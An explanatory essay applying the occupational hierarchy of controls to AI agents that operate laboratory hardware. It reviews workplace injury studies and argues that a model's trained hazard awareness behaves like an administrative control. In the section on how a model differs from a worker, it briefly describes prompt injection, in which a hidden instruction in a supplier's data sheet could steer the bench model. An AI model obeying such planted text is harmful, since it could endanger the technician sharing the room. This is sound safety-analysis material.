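# Applying the hierarchy of controls to AI agents that act in the physical world

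## The hierarchy of controls and the agents it is applied to

The hierarchy of controls ranks workplace safety measures, from those that remove a danger altogether down to those that leave it in place and give people protective equipment to wear. Safety agencies teach the ranking, machinery standards contain a version of it, and US rules on noise and airborne contaminants build on it. It was developed around human workers, who get tired, forget rules and take their goggles off. AI systems now do some of the same work. An embodied agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through a robot, an instrument or other machinery. It can lift a bottle or switch on a heater much as a technician can, and whoever builds one has to decide how to keep it from hurting people.

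### The five tiers

*Hierarchy of Controls*, a guidance page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists the controls in this order: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. Noise is a convenient example because *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), includes noise examples at several tiers.

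A workshop has a press that stamps brackets out of sheet steel, loudly enough to damage the hearing of anyone who works beside it for years. Elimination would mean redesigning the product so that it needs no brackets, and selling the press. Substitution would mean buying a different press that squeezes the metal slowly instead of striking it. If the old press has to stay, the owner can build a sound-damping enclosure around it. This is an engineering control, a physical or technical measure that protects people without anyone having to choose to be careful. An administrative control is a rule, procedure, warning or training course that works only if someone follows it. Here it might be a rota that keeps each worker's time at the press under two hours a day, plus a sign on the door. The last control is to give the workers earmuffs.

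The order depends on how much people have to do correctly every day for each control to work. Once the press is gone, they have nothing left to do. The enclosure works only if somebody shuts its door and replaces its seals. The rota works only if a supervisor enforces it even in a busy week, and the earmuffs work only if every worker wears them properly every shift. CDC ranks the first three tiers higher because they control exposure "without significant human interaction".

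*Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, gives a longer defence of the hierarchy. Engineering controls protect all workers equally because they don't depend on a good fit with each worker's face or ears, and instruments can measure how well they perform. They also allow for a backup. If the door of the enclosure jams open, workers can still put on earmuffs, but workers who rely on earmuffs from the start have nothing to fall back on.

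The same study described weaknesses in these controls. A ventilation system removes nothing once its fan stops. Substitutes can also be hazardous. Carbon tetrachloride, introduced to replace petroleum naphtha, proved toxic itself, and some of its own replacements later came under suspicion. The main objection was cost. OSHA estimated that controlling workplace lead exposure in one group of industries would cost nearly $130 million a year with engineering controls and about $78 million with respirators. Many employers argued that if both protect workers equally well, the cheaper option should be enough. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that many kinds of protective equipment had not been shown to work under real workplace conditions.

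Controls from different tiers can be used together. In an example from OSHA, an exhaust system still needs training, inspections and maintenance, which are administrative controls. A protective measure can also create a new hazard. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* warns against hearing protection that makes it hard to hear a vehicle's backup alarm.

The ranking came from practice more than theory. A 1938 American standard for protective equipment required no particular order, but its commentary remarked that removing a hazard is obviously better than shielding the worker from it. In granite cutting, for example, the dust should be drawn away before masks are handed out. By 1969 that preference was in the text of a national standard on respirators, and in 1971 OSHA copied the paragraph word for word into federal regulation. For injuries, as opposed to illnesses, the Office of Technology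 Assessment quotes a National Safety Council list of four steps, in order: eliminate the hazard, enclose or guard it at its source, train people to be aware of it and follow safe procedures, and prescribe protective equipment.

### The three steps of machinery design

Designers of machinery use a shorter version from ISO 12100, the basic machine-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization. The draft revision from ISO (2025) defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A spinning blade in a locked, empty building is therefore a hazard, but it puts nobody at risk until a person is exposed to it. Exposure depends on how often people enter the danger zone, how long they stay, how many go in and why they need to. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends on exposure, the likelihood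 of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm if one occurs. The definition of harm excludes property damage, such as a fire that guts an empty laboratory, but according to the standard the same method can assess such losses.

The designer then takes three steps in a fixed order:

1. Inherently safe design changes the machine itself so that the hazard disappears or shrinks. Lighter moving parts, weaker motors, rounded edges and gaps too narrow for a finger all belong here.
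2. Safeguarding deals with what design could not remove. It covers guards and protective devices, including the interlock, a device or piece of control logic that blocks or stops a machine unless a set condition is met.
3. Information for use tells the user about the risks that remain, through warnings, operating procedures, training requirements and advice on protective equipment.

Elimination and substitution fall roughly under the first step of ISO's scheme, and engineering controls under the second. The match isn't exact, since a limit on a motor's force counts as inherently safe design under ISO's scheme, but many safety officers would call it an engineering control. The two lowest tiers, administrative controls and personal protective equipment, fall under the third step because a manufacturer cannot enforce a work schedule or make workers wear helmets.

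ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) explained the order of the controls by their reliability. Measures inherent to the machine are likely to remain effective, but even well-designed safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow the information they receive. The 2025 draft repeats this explanation almost unchanged. It adds that training, experience and ability can affect risk, but designers may not substitute them for safe design or safeguarding wherever those are practicable. Designers must also consider the "relatively low reliability" of training, skill and protective equipment compared with proven technical measures.

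The ISO draft lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" among the reasons a machine may fail to perform its function, alongside failed components, software errors and power disturbances. The wording may still change, because public comment on a further draft ends on 14 September 2026, according to the German standards institute's entry for that draft (DIN, *Safety of machinery*, 2026).

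### A laboratory bench and the parts of its agent

Suppose a language model runs a chemistry bench with a robot arm, a hotplate and a bottle of flammable solvent, and a technician works in the same room. A chemist types a request to purify a powder by recrystallisation, which means dissolving it in hot solvent and letting the solution cool until clean crystals form. The danger, familiar from any teaching laboratory, is that solvent vapour mixes with air and a spark or a hot enough surface sets it alight.

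*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes one such system, CLAIRify (2023), which turned plain-language instructions into a structured plan, verified the plan as a program, worked out the robot's motions and carried out tasks including recrystallisation on a real robot. In *Chemist Eye*, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that a laboratory fire near mobile robots could be more severe because the robots run on flammable lithium batteries.

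In the imagined bench example, the chemist's request goes first to the model, which reads it, perhaps along with a camera image, and writes a plan: pour 50 millilitres of solvent into the flask, set the flask on the hotplate, and heat to 70 °C. A developer can add a control at this stage by training the model, writing instructions for it, or adding a guard model, a second AI model that checks the first one's plans. Hazard awareness, a model's ability to recognise a physical danger and choose a safe action in response, also belongs at this stage.

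The plan is only text until it reaches the equipment through a tool interface, a list of commands such as "move arm" or "set temperature" that the model may call. The simplest form of capability removal is to leave a dangerous command off the list, so that the agent has no means of performing the action. A designer can also require each command to pass a pre-execution check, a test run outside the agent, before it reaches hardware. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) sets the limit of its agent's authority near this point. The agent selects and interprets measurements within approved limits, while separate laboratory services keep authority over the instruments.

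Some laboratory agents have less tidy interfaces. *Labference* (2026) mentions instrument programs and coordinated robot workflows, but also manipulation policies, which are learned programs that steer an arm by sight. A person or a checking program can inspect less of what a manipulation policy does, because much of the arm's behavior is never expressed as a readable command.

The controller comes next. It consists of the electronics and software that carry out an instruction such as "70 °C". Many times a second, it reads a temperature sensor, compares the reading with the target and adjusts the current. It controls the joints of the arm in much the same way. Designers can build temperature ceilings, speed limits and interlocks into the controller. The arm's motors, its gripper and the heating element are the actuators, the parts that put energy into the room. A designer can choose weaker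 actuators or wire in a cut-out that involves no software. The technician comes after the actuators, and the technician's presence turns a hazard into a hazardous situation. A screen, more distance or a flame-resistant coat can still help protect the technician.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges similar parts in four layers. From lowest to highest, they are sensors and actuators; the operating system and middleware (software that passes messages between devices and programs); the models that perceive and plan; and the cloud services that train and update those models. A cloud update can change the model overnight without changing the wiring, so looking at the bench alone would not reveal the change. The paper's central observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began. On the bench, a temperature sensor that reads 20 degrees too low would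 mislead both the controller and the model.

For the fire hazard, one control from each tier might look like this:

| Tier | Control on the bench | Where it acts | What still has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Purify the powder by a method without solvent, such as sublimation, and keep the bottle off the bench | The materials, before the model plans anything | Nobody brings the solvent back |
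| Substitution | Use hot water, if the powder dissolves in it | The materials | Water adds no new danger with this powder |
| Engineering control | A thermal cut-out disconnects the hotplate well below the temperature at which the vapour ignites | The heating element | The cut-out works |
| Administrative control | A checklist tells the technician to cap the bottle and return it to its cabinet before each heated run | The people | The technician does so every time |
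| Personal protective equipment | Flame-resistant coat and safety glasses | The people | Everyone nearby wears them, and the fire stays small |

The model's own caution does not clearly fit any row of this table. OSHA's worksheet lists interlocks under engineering controls, and training and computer messages under administrative controls. But the worksheet is about protecting human workers, and a model that has learned to avoid fires resembles both a trained employee and a piece of equipment.

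### Where the weight should rest

Should the safety of such an agent rest mainly on the model's hazard awareness, or on controls that work whatever the model decides?

*Safe-SDL* (2026) observes that traditional laboratory safety frameworks assume a person is present at critical moments and able to judge and intervene. In an automated laboratory, many of those judgements are made by the AI model or not made at all.

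Some hazards seem to call for judgement because they are context-dependent and can't be captured by a measurable limit. Suppose the agent pours leftover solvent into a waste bottle that already holds nitric acid, a mixture that can react violently. The arm is moving slowly and the hotplate is cold, so neither a speed limit nor a thermal cut-out would trigger, but a model that has read the label might catch the mistake. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BEAKER*, a test of AI models on laboratory scenes, make the general point that the same apparatus, liquid level or connection can imply different risks depending on the current step of the experiment.

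One reason to use controls outside the model is that the model's caution cannot guarantee safe actions. Feng and colleagues note that safeguards on text do not check whether an action is within the limits of the hardware or the surroundings, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. An outside control such as a thermal cut-out trips at the same temperature whether or not the model has identified the danger.

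Feng and colleagues want both kinds of protection, so the practical dispute is over how much danger a designer may leave to the model's judgement and how much the designer must put out of the model's reach before anyone switches the bench on.

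## What workplace studies show about each tier

The hierarchy's ranking grew out of practice, and checking it requires comparing how many people get hurt with one kind of protection to how many get hurt with another kind or with none. Researchers have made such comparisons less often, and less well, than the confident tone of safety manuals would suggest.

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt. This systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes reviews of social research, covers 100 studies of 120 safety interventions, with searches up to July 2015. It includes only accidents, meaning sudden events that cause physical harm, and not deafness or lung disease. It therefore can't show whether enclosing a noisy press protects workers' hearing better than giving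 them earmuffs.

### How the reviewers graded the evidence

Sixteen of the 100 studies were randomised trials, which assign the new measure at random. Thirty were controlled before-and-after studies, which compare a group that got the measure with one that didn't, usually without random assignment. The remaining 54 were time series, which count injuries repeatedly before and after a change, many in a single workforce with no comparison group.

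Reviewers working in pairs checked each study for sources of bias and rated its quality. The team then graded the evidence on each type of intervention:

- Strong evidence needs at least three high-quality studies with consistent findings.
- Moderate evidence needs two high-quality studies, or three of medium and high quality.
- Limited evidence needs one high-quality study, or two of medium or high quality.
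- A single medium-quality study, or any number of low-quality ones, is insufficient.

"Consistent" means only that the estimates point the same way. A study can therefore count towards strong evidence even if its own result could easily be due to chance, which matters for engineering controls.

The reviewers rated only 38 of the 120 evaluations as high quality, 32 as medium and 50 as low. In almost all of them, researchers could not hide from the workers that they were getting a new safety measure. The reviewers also had too few studies of each type to test for publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished.

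### From odds ratios to injured workers

Most of the review's results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an injury with and without the measure. Suppose 10 workers in every 100 are injured over some period, so the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.111. The reviewers calculated an odds ratio of 0.44 for a redesigned production line, which lowers the odds to 0.111 × 0.44 = 0.049. Dividing 0.049 by 1.049 gives the share of workers injured, about 4.7 in 100. Teaching workers about hazards had an odds ratio of 0.90, which lowers the odds to 0.1, or about 9.1 injured workers in 100. The redesigned line would therefore spare about five workers in 100 from injury, and the teaching would spare about one.

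Each estimate comes with a 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. For teaching, the interval runs from 0.56 to 1.46, or from 5.9 to 14.0 injured workers per hundred in the same imaginary workplace. When an interval includes 1, the measure may have had no effect.

| Measure | Follow-up | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Studies behind the number | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
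| Engineering | Immediate | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.51 | One randomised trial of double surgical gloves | Limited |
| Engineering | Up to 1 year | 0.72 | 0.29 to 1.83 | One randomised trial of safety needles | Strong, together with the next row |
| Engineering | Up to 1 year | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.75 | Two controlled before-and-after studies, of needle-disposal containers and box cutters | Strong, together with the row above |
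| Engineering | 1 to 3 years | 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.74 | One redesigned paper-mill line | Insufficient |
| Engineering | Over 3 years | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.52 | One study of tree-felling machines that replaced chainsaws | Insufficient |
| Teaching about hazards | Up to 1 year | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.46 | Three controlled before-and-after studies | Limited, for no effect |

Several of the engineering numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, although they look much better than the teaching number. The 0.33 is for holes in surgeons' gloves, which are a risk of infection and not yet an injury. Many safety officers would also call a second glove personal protective equipment, but the reviewers put it under engineering because it forms a barrier between surgeon and patient.

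The 0.44 figure comes from one paper mill. Before the new line went in, accidents were about six times as frequent in the unit that got it as in the comparison unit. A unit with an unusually bad record tends to improve even without an intervention (regression to the mean). The reviewers considered this a serious risk and graded the evidence insufficient.

The short-term results were graded strong, but they rest on three comparisons, and in two of these the interval includes 1. The third, a study of safer containers for used needles and blades, shows that an engineering control can greatly reduce one kind of accident while reducing the total much less. The odds ratio was 0.18 (0.11 to 0.29) for injuries involving the containers, but 0.85 (0.74 to 0.99) for sharps injuries of all kinds, because a better container doesn't prevent needle pricks at the bedside.

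This also complicates comparisons between tiers. Researchers who test a device usually count the accidents it is supposed to prevent, while those who test a training course or a campaign often count every injury on the site, including many it didn't address. This difference may account for some of the apparent advantage of engineering. It can't explain the 0.90 for teaching, though, because two of the three studies behind that figure counted needlestick injuries, which were the subject of the teaching.

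Few studies compare the tiers directly. In one study of young, inexperienced workers who opened boxes at work, a safer cutter had an odds ratio of 0.51 (0.19 to 1.37) and a 15-minute training session 0.91 (0.39 to 2.12). The cutter had the lower ratio, as the hierarchy predicts. The randomised trial of safety needles found the opposite order, with an odds ratio of 0.72 for the needles and 0.45 (0.15 to 1.31) for an hour-long interactive talk in another arm. None of these four results is distinguishable from no effect, so neither study settles which tier works better.

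Logging in West Virginia provides a better contrast. Companies that replaced chainsaw work with felling machines saw the large fall shown in the table, an odds ratio of 0.27. A separate state initiative combined eight hours of training for company representatives with site visits and financial incentives, and its odds ratio was 1.00 (0.44 to 2.27). The companies chose whether to buy the machines, and those that did may have differed in other ways, but both results come from the same trade and state, and the gap between them is wide.

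### Whether workers had to choose

Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that engineered changes worked best where they required no "decision-to-use" by workers. This is the most useful finding for anyone who wants to apply the hierarchy outside human workplaces.

The main example is the needlestick injury, a prick from a used needle that can transmit HIV or hepatitis. In two of the studies, hospitals trained staff on a safer device and then removed the old ones. In the first, a safety version of the butterfly needle, a small winged needle, cut the injury rate to a fifth (rate ratio 0.20, 0.07 to 0.55), and the improvement lasted through 18 months of follow-up. In the second, safety devices replaced conventional needles and the rate roughly halved (0.49, 0.43 to 0.56). An 800-bed hospital in Texas introduced safety syringes and needle-free drip systems, but staff could still get the older devices,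 and the rate fell by only about a fifth (0.78, 0.65 to 0.93).

Another study examined an intermediate case, a hospital programme that had removed the old needles but still required workers to trigger a sheath to cover the point after drawing blood. The odds ratio was 0.62 (0.51 to 0.75). People can make one choice when they pick up a device and another when they operate it, and the programme had removed only the first.

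The results fall in the order the theory predicts, but that may be partly coincidence. The studies took place in different hospitals with different devices, and nobody randomly assigned hospitals to clear out their old stock. The Texas hospital might have improved less for some other reason.

In controlled studies, passive engineering controls, which protect without any action by the worker, had a pooled odds ratio of 0.31 (0.24 to 0.42). In the time series, the pooled figures were 0.58 (0.46 to 0.71) for passive controls and 0.55 (0.30 to 1.01) for active ones, which someone has to operate. These two estimates are almost identical, and the main difference is that the passive one is more precise. The reviewers nevertheless took the results as a sign that passive controls work better.

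It isn't always clear which controls belong in which group. Ceiling lifts for moving patients cut muscle and joint injuries in three care homes (rate ratio 0.56, 0.47 to 0.67). The reviewers list these lifts in one passage among the changes that worked independently of human behaviour, but in their conclusions they cite the same study as an example of equipment that staff must decide to use. Mobile lifts clearly depend on staff deciding to use them. At one medical centre they made no difference (1.01, 0.79 to 1.29), and few staff had adopted them.

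The effects of two US legal requirements give some independent support for the idea. A law passed in 2000 required hospitals to use safer needles, and needlestick injuries fell by about a third (ratio 0.68, interval 0.66 to 0.70). Another rule required training for surface miners, but the reviewers did not attribute any decline in injuries to it. Both requirements applied to employers, but only the needle law changed the equipment workers used.

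Together, the needlestick studies give good evidence that removing the old device is part of the control. If the old syringe stays in the drawer next to the safer one, protection still depends on which one a tired nurse picks, much as a machine guard depends on the operator not taping down its switch.

### Rules, goggles and the threat of dismissal

The review has little evidence on the lower tiers. Only two studies covered administrative controls by themselves. In one, small liquor stores adopted safer ways of handling cash along with better lighting and signs, and robberies fell, most of all in the stores that followed more of the advice. (Better lighting is arguably an engineering control.) In the other, new rules for handling blood and body fluids had no significant effect on critical care nurses' exposure, and the reviewers couldn't calculate an effect size. They judged the evidence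 insufficient to show whether administrative controls work.

The review has no separate category for personal protective equipment, and it counts elimination and substitution as engineering controls. It recommends that future studies separate them. The review therefore can't show whether elimination works better than substitution, or whether administrative controls work better than protective equipment. It mostly compares changes to the workplace with attempts to change the worker, a coarser distinction than the hierarchy's five tiers.

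One study in the review shows that a low-tier control can work extremely well. A Norwegian employer of metalworkers made eye protection compulsory. Workers who didn't comply got two warnings and were then dismissed. Eye injuries fell by 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the rate was still low ten years later. In a plant of 500 people who each work 1,800 hours a year, that would be a drop from five or six eye injuries a year to one every two to three years.

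The evidence is simple rates over time from one setting, so other changes may have contributed. But few engineering controls in the review did as well, most likely because almost everybody wore the goggles. Gentler methods achieved less. In Italy, a campaign for small metalworking firms combined a tailored brochure, radio and television messages and individual talks with physicians, and eye injuries fell by 42%. In stone quarries in southern India, a trial found no clear difference between workers who got repeated education about protective eyewear and those who got a single session (0.80, 0.40 to 1.60).

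An employer who can keep compliance close to 100% can therefore get better results from goggles than their ranking suggests. Few employers can watch every worker closely enough to do this, and many would not want to fire people for not wearing goggles.

The effect of engineering controls, by contrast, may fade. The reviewers found strong evidence of a moderate effect at one to three years of follow-up. In time series with more than three years of follow-up, they found limited evidence of only a small effect, based on five evaluations, none of them high quality. They don't explain the difference, and it may reflect only the quality of the studies. Another possible explanation comes from a hospital programme that combined lifting equipment with training. Back injuries declined while the programme was being set up but less so afterwards, and its investigators pointed to shrinking funds, trouble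 storing the equipment and waning interest.

### Training and the missing injury counts

Training is the measure employers use most often, and it is easy to misread the evidence and overestimate or underestimate its effect.

In *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2011) reviewed 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007 and sorted the outcomes into knowledge, attitudes, behaviour and health. They found strong evidence that training changes workers' behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it reduces symptoms, injuries or illness. They advised employers to keep training people but not to expect large effects on health.

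This gap has two possible explanations. Training may make people somewhat more careful, but not enough to prevent injuries, because a single lapse can cause an accident. Or training may prevent injuries, but the trials were too small to show it, since injuries are rare whereas behaviour is easy to observe. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because so few researchers count injuries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) describes a review of 90 evaluations of safety training, only three of which measured accident or injury rates.

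Where researchers did count accidents, the results were mixed. A back-care programme for about 4,000 US postal workers, with classes, training and individual coaching, had no detectable effect on injuries (1.11, 0.90 to 1.37). The best result for training comes from a Swedish telephone company that tried four approaches with its drivers and followed them for about two years:

| Approach | Odds ratio for accidents | 95% interval |
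|---|---|---|
| Small-group discussions of road safety | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Practical driver training, nearly eight hours | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.83 |
| Group bonus that shrank with each accident | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.96 |
| Safety campaign with films and leaflets | 1.39 | 0.96 to 2.01 |

The training consisted of manoeuvring, skid control and commentary driving, mostly on real roads. It was far more substantial than a lecture, and its result is comparable to that of many engineering controls. The bonus figure is suspect because reporting a dent cost a driver's colleagues money, which gave drivers a reason not to report. The discussions may have involved more than talking, since the company had agreed to follow up on the drivers' suggestions, and the reviewers worried that the discussions, like the bonus, had affected reporting.

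Dyreborg and colleagues graded the evidence for a medium-term effect of safety training as limited, based only on the study of this company. They advise employers not to expect training alone to lower injury rates. That seems right as a default for the short courses most workers get, but too strong as a general rule, given the results for the Swedish drivers. Training also contributes to the success of better equipment. The hospitals that did best with safety needles taught their staff to use them before removing the old ones.

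None of these studies could show whether a model trained to notice hazards has the same weaknesses as a trained worker.

### Later reviews and the gaps in other industries

The Lloyd's Register Foundation report, written by researchers at RAND Europe, starts where the Campbell searches ended and covers 53 reviews published since 2015. One of these is the review by Dyreborg and colleagues, so the two sources are not fully independent. The report's conclusions are more cautious. The researchers found that some interventions work in particular settings, but they could not draw general conclusions about what works across industries. Most of the underlying studies were poor, and only 18 of the 53 reviews met a high methodological standard.

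Twelve of the reviews in the report dealt with education and training, and only four with technology and engineering. One team looked for controlled studies of technical measures to reduce noise at company level and found none. Apparently, no such study had evaluated sound-damping enclosures, a textbook engineering control.

Dyreborg and colleagues speak of strong evidence, while Lloyd's Register Foundation declines to generalise. This difference is largely due to where the evidence comes from. Of the 17 studies of engineering controls in the Campbell review, 12 took place in healthcare, and most of those concerned needles and other sharp instruments. The evidence for safer needles is good, but there are few injury counts for paper mills, farms or robots, so extending the finding to them depends on arguing that the same mechanism is at work.

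Construction has the highest injury rates of the major industries, yet Cochrane's *Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers* found only 17 usable studies in searches up to April 2017 and rated the evidence as very low quality for every comparison. Nine studies of new regulations had conflicting results, so it is unclear whether regulations reduce injuries. Safety training did not significantly reduce non-fatal injuries. A safety campaign seemed to help when a single company ran it, but not when it covered a whole region.

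The intervention in the Cochrane review closest to an engineering control is a subsidy for safer scaffolding. Before the subsidy, the companies that received it had 3.89 times the comparison group's risk of injuries from falls. Afterwards the ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.30 to 2.91. The change is large, but these companies, like the paper mill, started with an unusually bad record. According to the review, most of the measures that safety manuals recommend for construction have never been adequately evaluated.

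The Campbell reviewers found no study of an engineering control used alone in construction. They did include a study of nail guns, conducted while a safer trigger and training were both spreading through the trade. Over four years, injuries per hour of tool use fell by 43%. The investigators had recorded which trigger each worker used and whether they had been trained, and in every year the trigger accounted for more of the benefit than training did. The study was observational and the overall trend just missed statistical significance, but few other studies have measured both kinds of protection in the same workers doing the same job.

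### An objection from hospitals

Healthcare has readily adopted the hierarchy. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* (2026) describes a course that encouraged patient safety specialists in England's National Health Service (NHS) to use the hierarchy to judge safety measures. The course, which 483 people completed, ranked training and procedures among the least effective measures. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (2026) uses the hierarchy to sort the recommendations in mental healthcare incident reports into three tiers, with administrative controls at the bottom.

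Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, argue that this is a mistake. They studied four NHS hospital teams trained to find hazards before anyone was harmed. The teams planned 42 safety measures in total, such as a trolley that kept the equipment for treating sepsis in one place, and prescribing software that held back a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. By the standard hierarchy, 35 of the 42 were administrative controls and therefore weak, six were engineering controls, and one was a substitution.

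Liberati and colleagues think the ranking itself is at fault, rather than hospital staff's ability to design safety measures, for three reasons. It groups very different measures together, so that a slide show and a week of realistic team simulation both count as "training". It ignores whether a measure fits the hazard, so a low-ranked measure gets no credit for addressing the actual cause. It also leaves out the factors that determine whether a measure stays in use on the ward, such as support from managers and influential clinicians. They would prefer to sort measures by type without ranking them, and choose by how well each fits the hazard and the setting.

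The first objection is sound, as the Campbell review shows. Its studies of teaching and training range from a 14-minute video for loggers, which had no measurable effect, to the Swedish driving course. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. When two authors classified the 42 measures separately, they agreed on about 86% and put the other six in different tiers.

But the study doesn't show that the 35 "weak" measures worked, because it classified the plans without comparing their effects on patients. The count shows which measures clinical teams choose, and the case against the ranking rests on argument and other researchers' studies. The best evidence for the ranking, the needlestick studies, also comes from hospitals.

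Differences between the hazards explain part of the disagreement. A used needle is a physical object, and a manufacturer can cover its point or design it out. Two of the four teams wanted staff to recognise and treat sepsis and blood clots promptly, and the other two wanted to prevent medication errors. With sepsis, the danger is that a doctor or nurse fails to notice the patient's condition. A physical guard can't prevent this, although a checklist, a better handover or a check by a second person might catch it. The hierarchy is a good guide where a physical change can address the hazard, but where the danger is a missed judgement, as with context-dependent hazards on a laboratory bench, the top tiers may offer no controls, and the quality of the lower-tier controls then matters a great deal.

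## Whether a model's hazard awareness counts as an administrative control

Suppose the chemist asks the bench agent to warm a flask of "pet ether", a laboratory nickname for a very flammable petroleum solvent. The developer has trained the model to avoid fires and has told it never to heat a flammable solvent unless the extractor fan is running. This rule is in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every request. To keep the technician safe, the model has to recognize that pet ether is flammable, apply the rule and check the fan. If it gets any of these wrong, neither the training nor the rule will stop the hotplate from heating.

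The argument for calling hazard awareness an administrative control is that a system prompt is a written procedure and safety training is, at least in name, training. More importantly, they protect in the same way as a worker's rulebook and training, because they work only if the model recognises the hazard and acts on it every time. If the model gets each of the three steps right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, it handles about 97% of such requests safely and sends the other 3% to the hotplate.

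Wayne, a software engineer, makes a similar point in *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*. In every example of the hierarchy he had seen, it takes effort to break an engineering control and to follow an administrative one. A rushed or forgetful worker can therefore break a rule without trying, but has to make an effort to bypass a machine guard.

A model's trained caution can resemble either an engineering control or an administrative one. It is like a guard when someone wants the model to do something dangerous, because they may have to work hard to get around the training. But in most laboratory accidents, nobody is trying to get around anything. The chemist who typed "pet ether" wanted clean crystals, and the model could fail by not recognizing the hazard, so in accidents of this kind safety training works more like a rule.

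### How a model differs from a trained worker

The most obvious reason not to classify a model's hazard awareness as an administrative control is that a model does not get tired. It doesn't skip the fan check because it is Friday afternoon, or because the last hundred checks found nothing wrong. Fatigue and haste are a large part of why safety officers distrust rules, so a control without these weaknesses might deserve a higher place in the hierarchy.

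A model's hazard awareness probably deserves more trust than the same rule pinned to a wall, but models have their own sources of inconsistency. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, notes that engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input doesn't always produce the same response. The agencies also warn of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the material a model reads in order to steer it. On the bench, a supplier's data sheet could contain such a hidden instruction. A model doesn't get tired, which removes one cause of missed hazards, but the protection still depends on a correct decision each time.

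Another argument is that developers can copy one trained disposition to every unit. A factory with 500 workers has to train each of them, and some may not pay attention. A developer who teaches a model that petroleum ether is flammable can have the same model running at 500 lab benches by the next morning.

The developer also copies the model's gaps. If the model can't identify the same solvent by another nickname, it will miss it on all 500 benches. Among 500 technicians, somebody would probably recognise the name and tell the others. Copying makes hazard awareness more uniform, which helps when the training is good but hurts when it has gaps. It also weakens any arrangement in which one copy of a model checks another.

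The argument from measurement is more persuasive. A developer can put a model through 3,000 staged near-fires over a weekend and count how many it misses, which nobody can do with a technician. Researchers have measured such error rates. Engineers can account for a control's failure rate if they know it, but they rarely know it for administrative controls.

Showing that a model has a low failure rate takes many tests. If a model misses a fraction *p* of hazards, its chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a miss, because a model that misses one in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of achieving that. For one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. The tests also have to resemble the situations the model will encounter on a real bench, and 3,000 rewordings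 of the same spilled-solvent scene don't count as 3,000 independent tests. After a significant update to the model, the tester has to show that the result still holds.

Besides testing a relay, engineers who certify it can examine how it works, list the ways it can break, and draw on decades of records for similar parts. CISA and its partners note that language models often operate opaquely, and they call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate in industrial settings. Being measurable gives a model's hazard awareness an advantage over a training course for people, but measurement does not yet provide the kind of assurance engineers have about a good relay.

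A model's training also seems to be part of its design because of when it happens. The designer's sequence in ISO 12100 starts with safe design and leaves training to the user at the end, but a developer trains the model before anyone buys it, so the user can't forget to do it.

This correctly describes who does what, which matters for responsibility: a laboratory should not have to teach a model that solvents burn. But ISO justifies its order by how reliably each measure works in use. A nurse's education also takes place before the hospital hires her, but that doesn't put it in the same category as a machine guard. The company that builds the bench often didn't train the model, so for that company the model's caution is a property of a purchased component, which the supplier may change.

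The last argument is that hazard awareness belongs higher in the hierarchy. If the agent itself is the hazard, replacing a reckless model with a careful one looks like substitution, like replacing a loud press with a quiet one.

Whether switching to a safer language model counts as substitution depends on what the new model can no longer do. Wayne separates the tiers with a rule of thumb that he admits is imperfect: a substitution, unlike an engineering control, cannot fail. His example is a shell (a window for typing commands) that reaches only a copy of the database, so no command typed into it can damage the real data. A safer language model doesn't meet this standard, because it can still issue every command the old one could, even if it issues the dangerous ones less often. Replacing the language model with a fixed program that can run only three recipes, none involving heat, would be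 a proper substitution.

Risk includes probability. If the old model ordered a dangerous heating step once in 100 runs and the new one does so once in 10,000, the technician is much safer, whatever the control's tier, and a laboratory with that choice should use the new model. But the vapour and the hotplate are still there, and the technician's protection still depends on the model's decisions. A new model can also be worse in some respect that nobody thought to test.

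A model's hazard awareness works like an administrative control, although it may be a far better one than any workforce could provide. Its tier in the hierarchy describes how the protection can fail, and how often it fails has to be measured separately.

### What the injury studies can support

The Campbell reviewers found little evidence that teaching people about hazards prevents injuries. Their numbers are about people, so they don't show that safety training for models hardly works.

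The weak results in those studies are poor evidence about training a model, because they came from short courses for busy people and reflect human memory, habit and attention. Training changes a model's decision-making much more thoroughly than a lecture changes a nurse's. Even among people, low-tier controls did well where the instruction was thorough, as with the Swedish drivers, or where compliance was close to complete, as with the Norwegian metalworkers. A developer might be able to get that kind of compliance from a model without a sanction such as dismissal.

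Another difference is that the nurse who decides whether to use the safer needle is the one who could get pricked, while a model that turns on a hotplate can't be burned. This could make the model worse at preventing injuries, since it has none of its own to avoid, or better, since people often take risks with their own safety that they would not take with someone else's. We can't tell which from the injury studies.

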